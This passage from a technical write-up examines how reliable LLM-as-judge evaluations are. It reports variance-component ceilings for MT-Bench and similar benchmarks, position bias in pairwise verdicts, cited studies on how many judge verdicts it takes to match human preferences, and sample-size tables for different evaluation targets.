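where *I*, *J* and *R* are the numbers of items, judges and runs, and each name stands for a variance component. Reliability is the variance between systems divided by that variance plus the error variance. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term except system×judge disappears, so

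reliability → system variance / (system variance + system×judge variance)

Anand's published results for MT-Bench imply a system variance of about 0.044 and a system×judge variance of about 0.029. The other variance terms add up to about 0.67 divided by the number of items. With one judge and one run, reliability is 0.46 with 30 items, 0.58 with 300 and 0.60 with 3,000. Adding a second judge at 30 items raises reliability to about 0.59, slightly more than using ten times as many items with one judge.

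The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator might have used. Anand excludes weak, outdated and duplicate judges and bases the main conclusions on the six current ones.

| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items: nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items: six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
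| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Items chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Anand's results suggest that adding items raises a single judge's reliability very slowly as it nears its maximum. With MT-Bench's own scoring prompt, 10-point scale and reference answers, a single judge needed 77 items to reach a reliability of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78. Anand also concludes that one current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items, but the estimated maximum of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, which doesn't rule out 0.8.

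Those scoring instructions mattered more than most increases in panel size. On the same questions, systems and judges, they raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 from 18 to 3.

If the evaluator treats the judge as a fixed facet, its preferences count as signal and the ceiling disappears.

Anand also found that a single run was best at every budget examined. With 120 calls on MT-Bench, the best design used 30 items and 4 judges, and with 1,080 calls it used 108 items and 10 judges.

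### Pairwise verdicts and small differences

The ceiling was close to 1 when the judges made pairwise choices. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions in both orders. The estimated ceiling for one judge was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. Dropping the 2023 models lowered the estimate to between 0.954 and 0.974.

In pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This position effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who uses only one order could mistake position bias for progress.

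A high ceiling also doesn't mean that one judge can detect small differences. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and such large differences are easy to rank. Anand calculates the smallest difference that would be statistically significant as

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

With one judge that sees each pair of answers in both orders, the threshold is 19.1 points for 30 questions and 10.1 for 500. Based on Anand's variance components, it would still be about 9 points with unlimited questions. About 70% of the published improvements were below the threshold for one judge.

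For pointwise scores on a 5-point scale, the threshold for MT-Bench was 0.54 points at its usual 80 questions, and all 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller. Those improvements may still be real, because the threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and Anand's generic instructions, and it applies to differences that should hold across judges. However, a true difference exactly at the threshold would be significant only about half the time. It would have to be about 1.4 times as large to have an 80% chance of significance.

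### When more verdicts don't lead to the human preference

More verdicts give a more precise estimate of how often the judge picks a system, which may differ from how often people would. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y, but the judge picks X on only 48% of questions. X will win a majority of 25 verdicts about 42% of the time by chance, but a majority of 1,000 verdicts only about 10% of the time.

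Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how many verdicts judges need to reproduce human preferences. Five judges from three providers compared pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The test used 4,000 votes on nine systems. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses in advance, although they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some results.

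For each pair of systems, they drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95% of samples favoured the system that people preferred. The table covers the 23 pairs on which the human votes split at least 60 to 40.

| Source of verdicts | Pairs settled with 25 | Pairs settled with 50 or 100 | Pairs not settled with 100 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
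| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than people did because each of their verdicts was less noisy than a single user's vote. The other three judges failed to settle between 26% and 70% of the pairs. No sample was larger than 100, so these judges might still reach the human preference with more verdicts. But some of the unsettled pairs may be near-ties for the judge, and these could settle in either direction.

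Only some of the failures are clear reversals, where the judge and people significantly prefer different systems. Among the 23 pairs with a statistically significant human preference, Luna had a significant preference on 14 and disagreed with people on seven of those. Opus disagreed on two of its 17 significant preferences, and Sonnet on two of its 19. In these cases, more verdicts would probably make the judge more confident in the system that people liked less. The judge may still be right, because the human votes measure popularity, not correctness. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor match with the human votes.

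Agreement between two judges did not replace human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the human preference on the same 22 of the 23 pairs and were both wrong on the remaining pair. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's reversals but left a conclusion on only eight pairs.

A few human labels can address the problem more directly. Arawjo shows that significance tests on raw judge scores can produce false findings even when a judge agrees substantially with people, because they treat the judge's bias as a real difference. Arawjo proposes correcting this with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the bias from a human-labelled subset and adjusts the result for all items. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and the judge's scores are worth using only if they track human scores well enough.

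### Sample sizes by target

The figures below are for independent calls. "Stable" means that repeating the whole procedure would give the judge's usual verdict at least 95% of the time.

| Target | Design | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun disagreement near 14%, within 7 points | Two runs per item | 100 items |
| Rerun disagreement near 14%, within 3 points | Two runs per item | 600 items |
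| Difference between rerun disagreement of 14% and 10% | Two runs per item, separate items for each judge | 1,000 items per judge |
| Kappa with a standard error of 0.05, at 92% raw agreement and half passes | Two runs per item | 120 items |
| The same, with 94% passes | Two runs per item | 1,300 items by the full formula, 2,300 by the simple one |
| Cycle rate near 9%, within 3 points, for one question | All pairs among 30 answers | 435 verdicts |
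| Stable verdict when one call gives the usual verdict 90% of the time | Majority vote on one item | 3 calls |
| Stable verdict when one call gives the usual verdict 60% of the time | Majority vote on one item | 65 calls |
| Score reliability of 0.8, starting from 0.575 | Average of repeated scores | 3 runs per answer |
| True win rate of 55% against an even split | One pairwise verdict per question | 780 questions |
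| System reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench, in Anand's study | 30 items, three runs, generic instructions | 5 current judges |
| Human preference between two systems, in Han and Kim's study | Pairwise verdicts in both orders | 25 questions for the best judges on 22 of 23 pairs; more than 100, if ever, for the worst judge on 16 |
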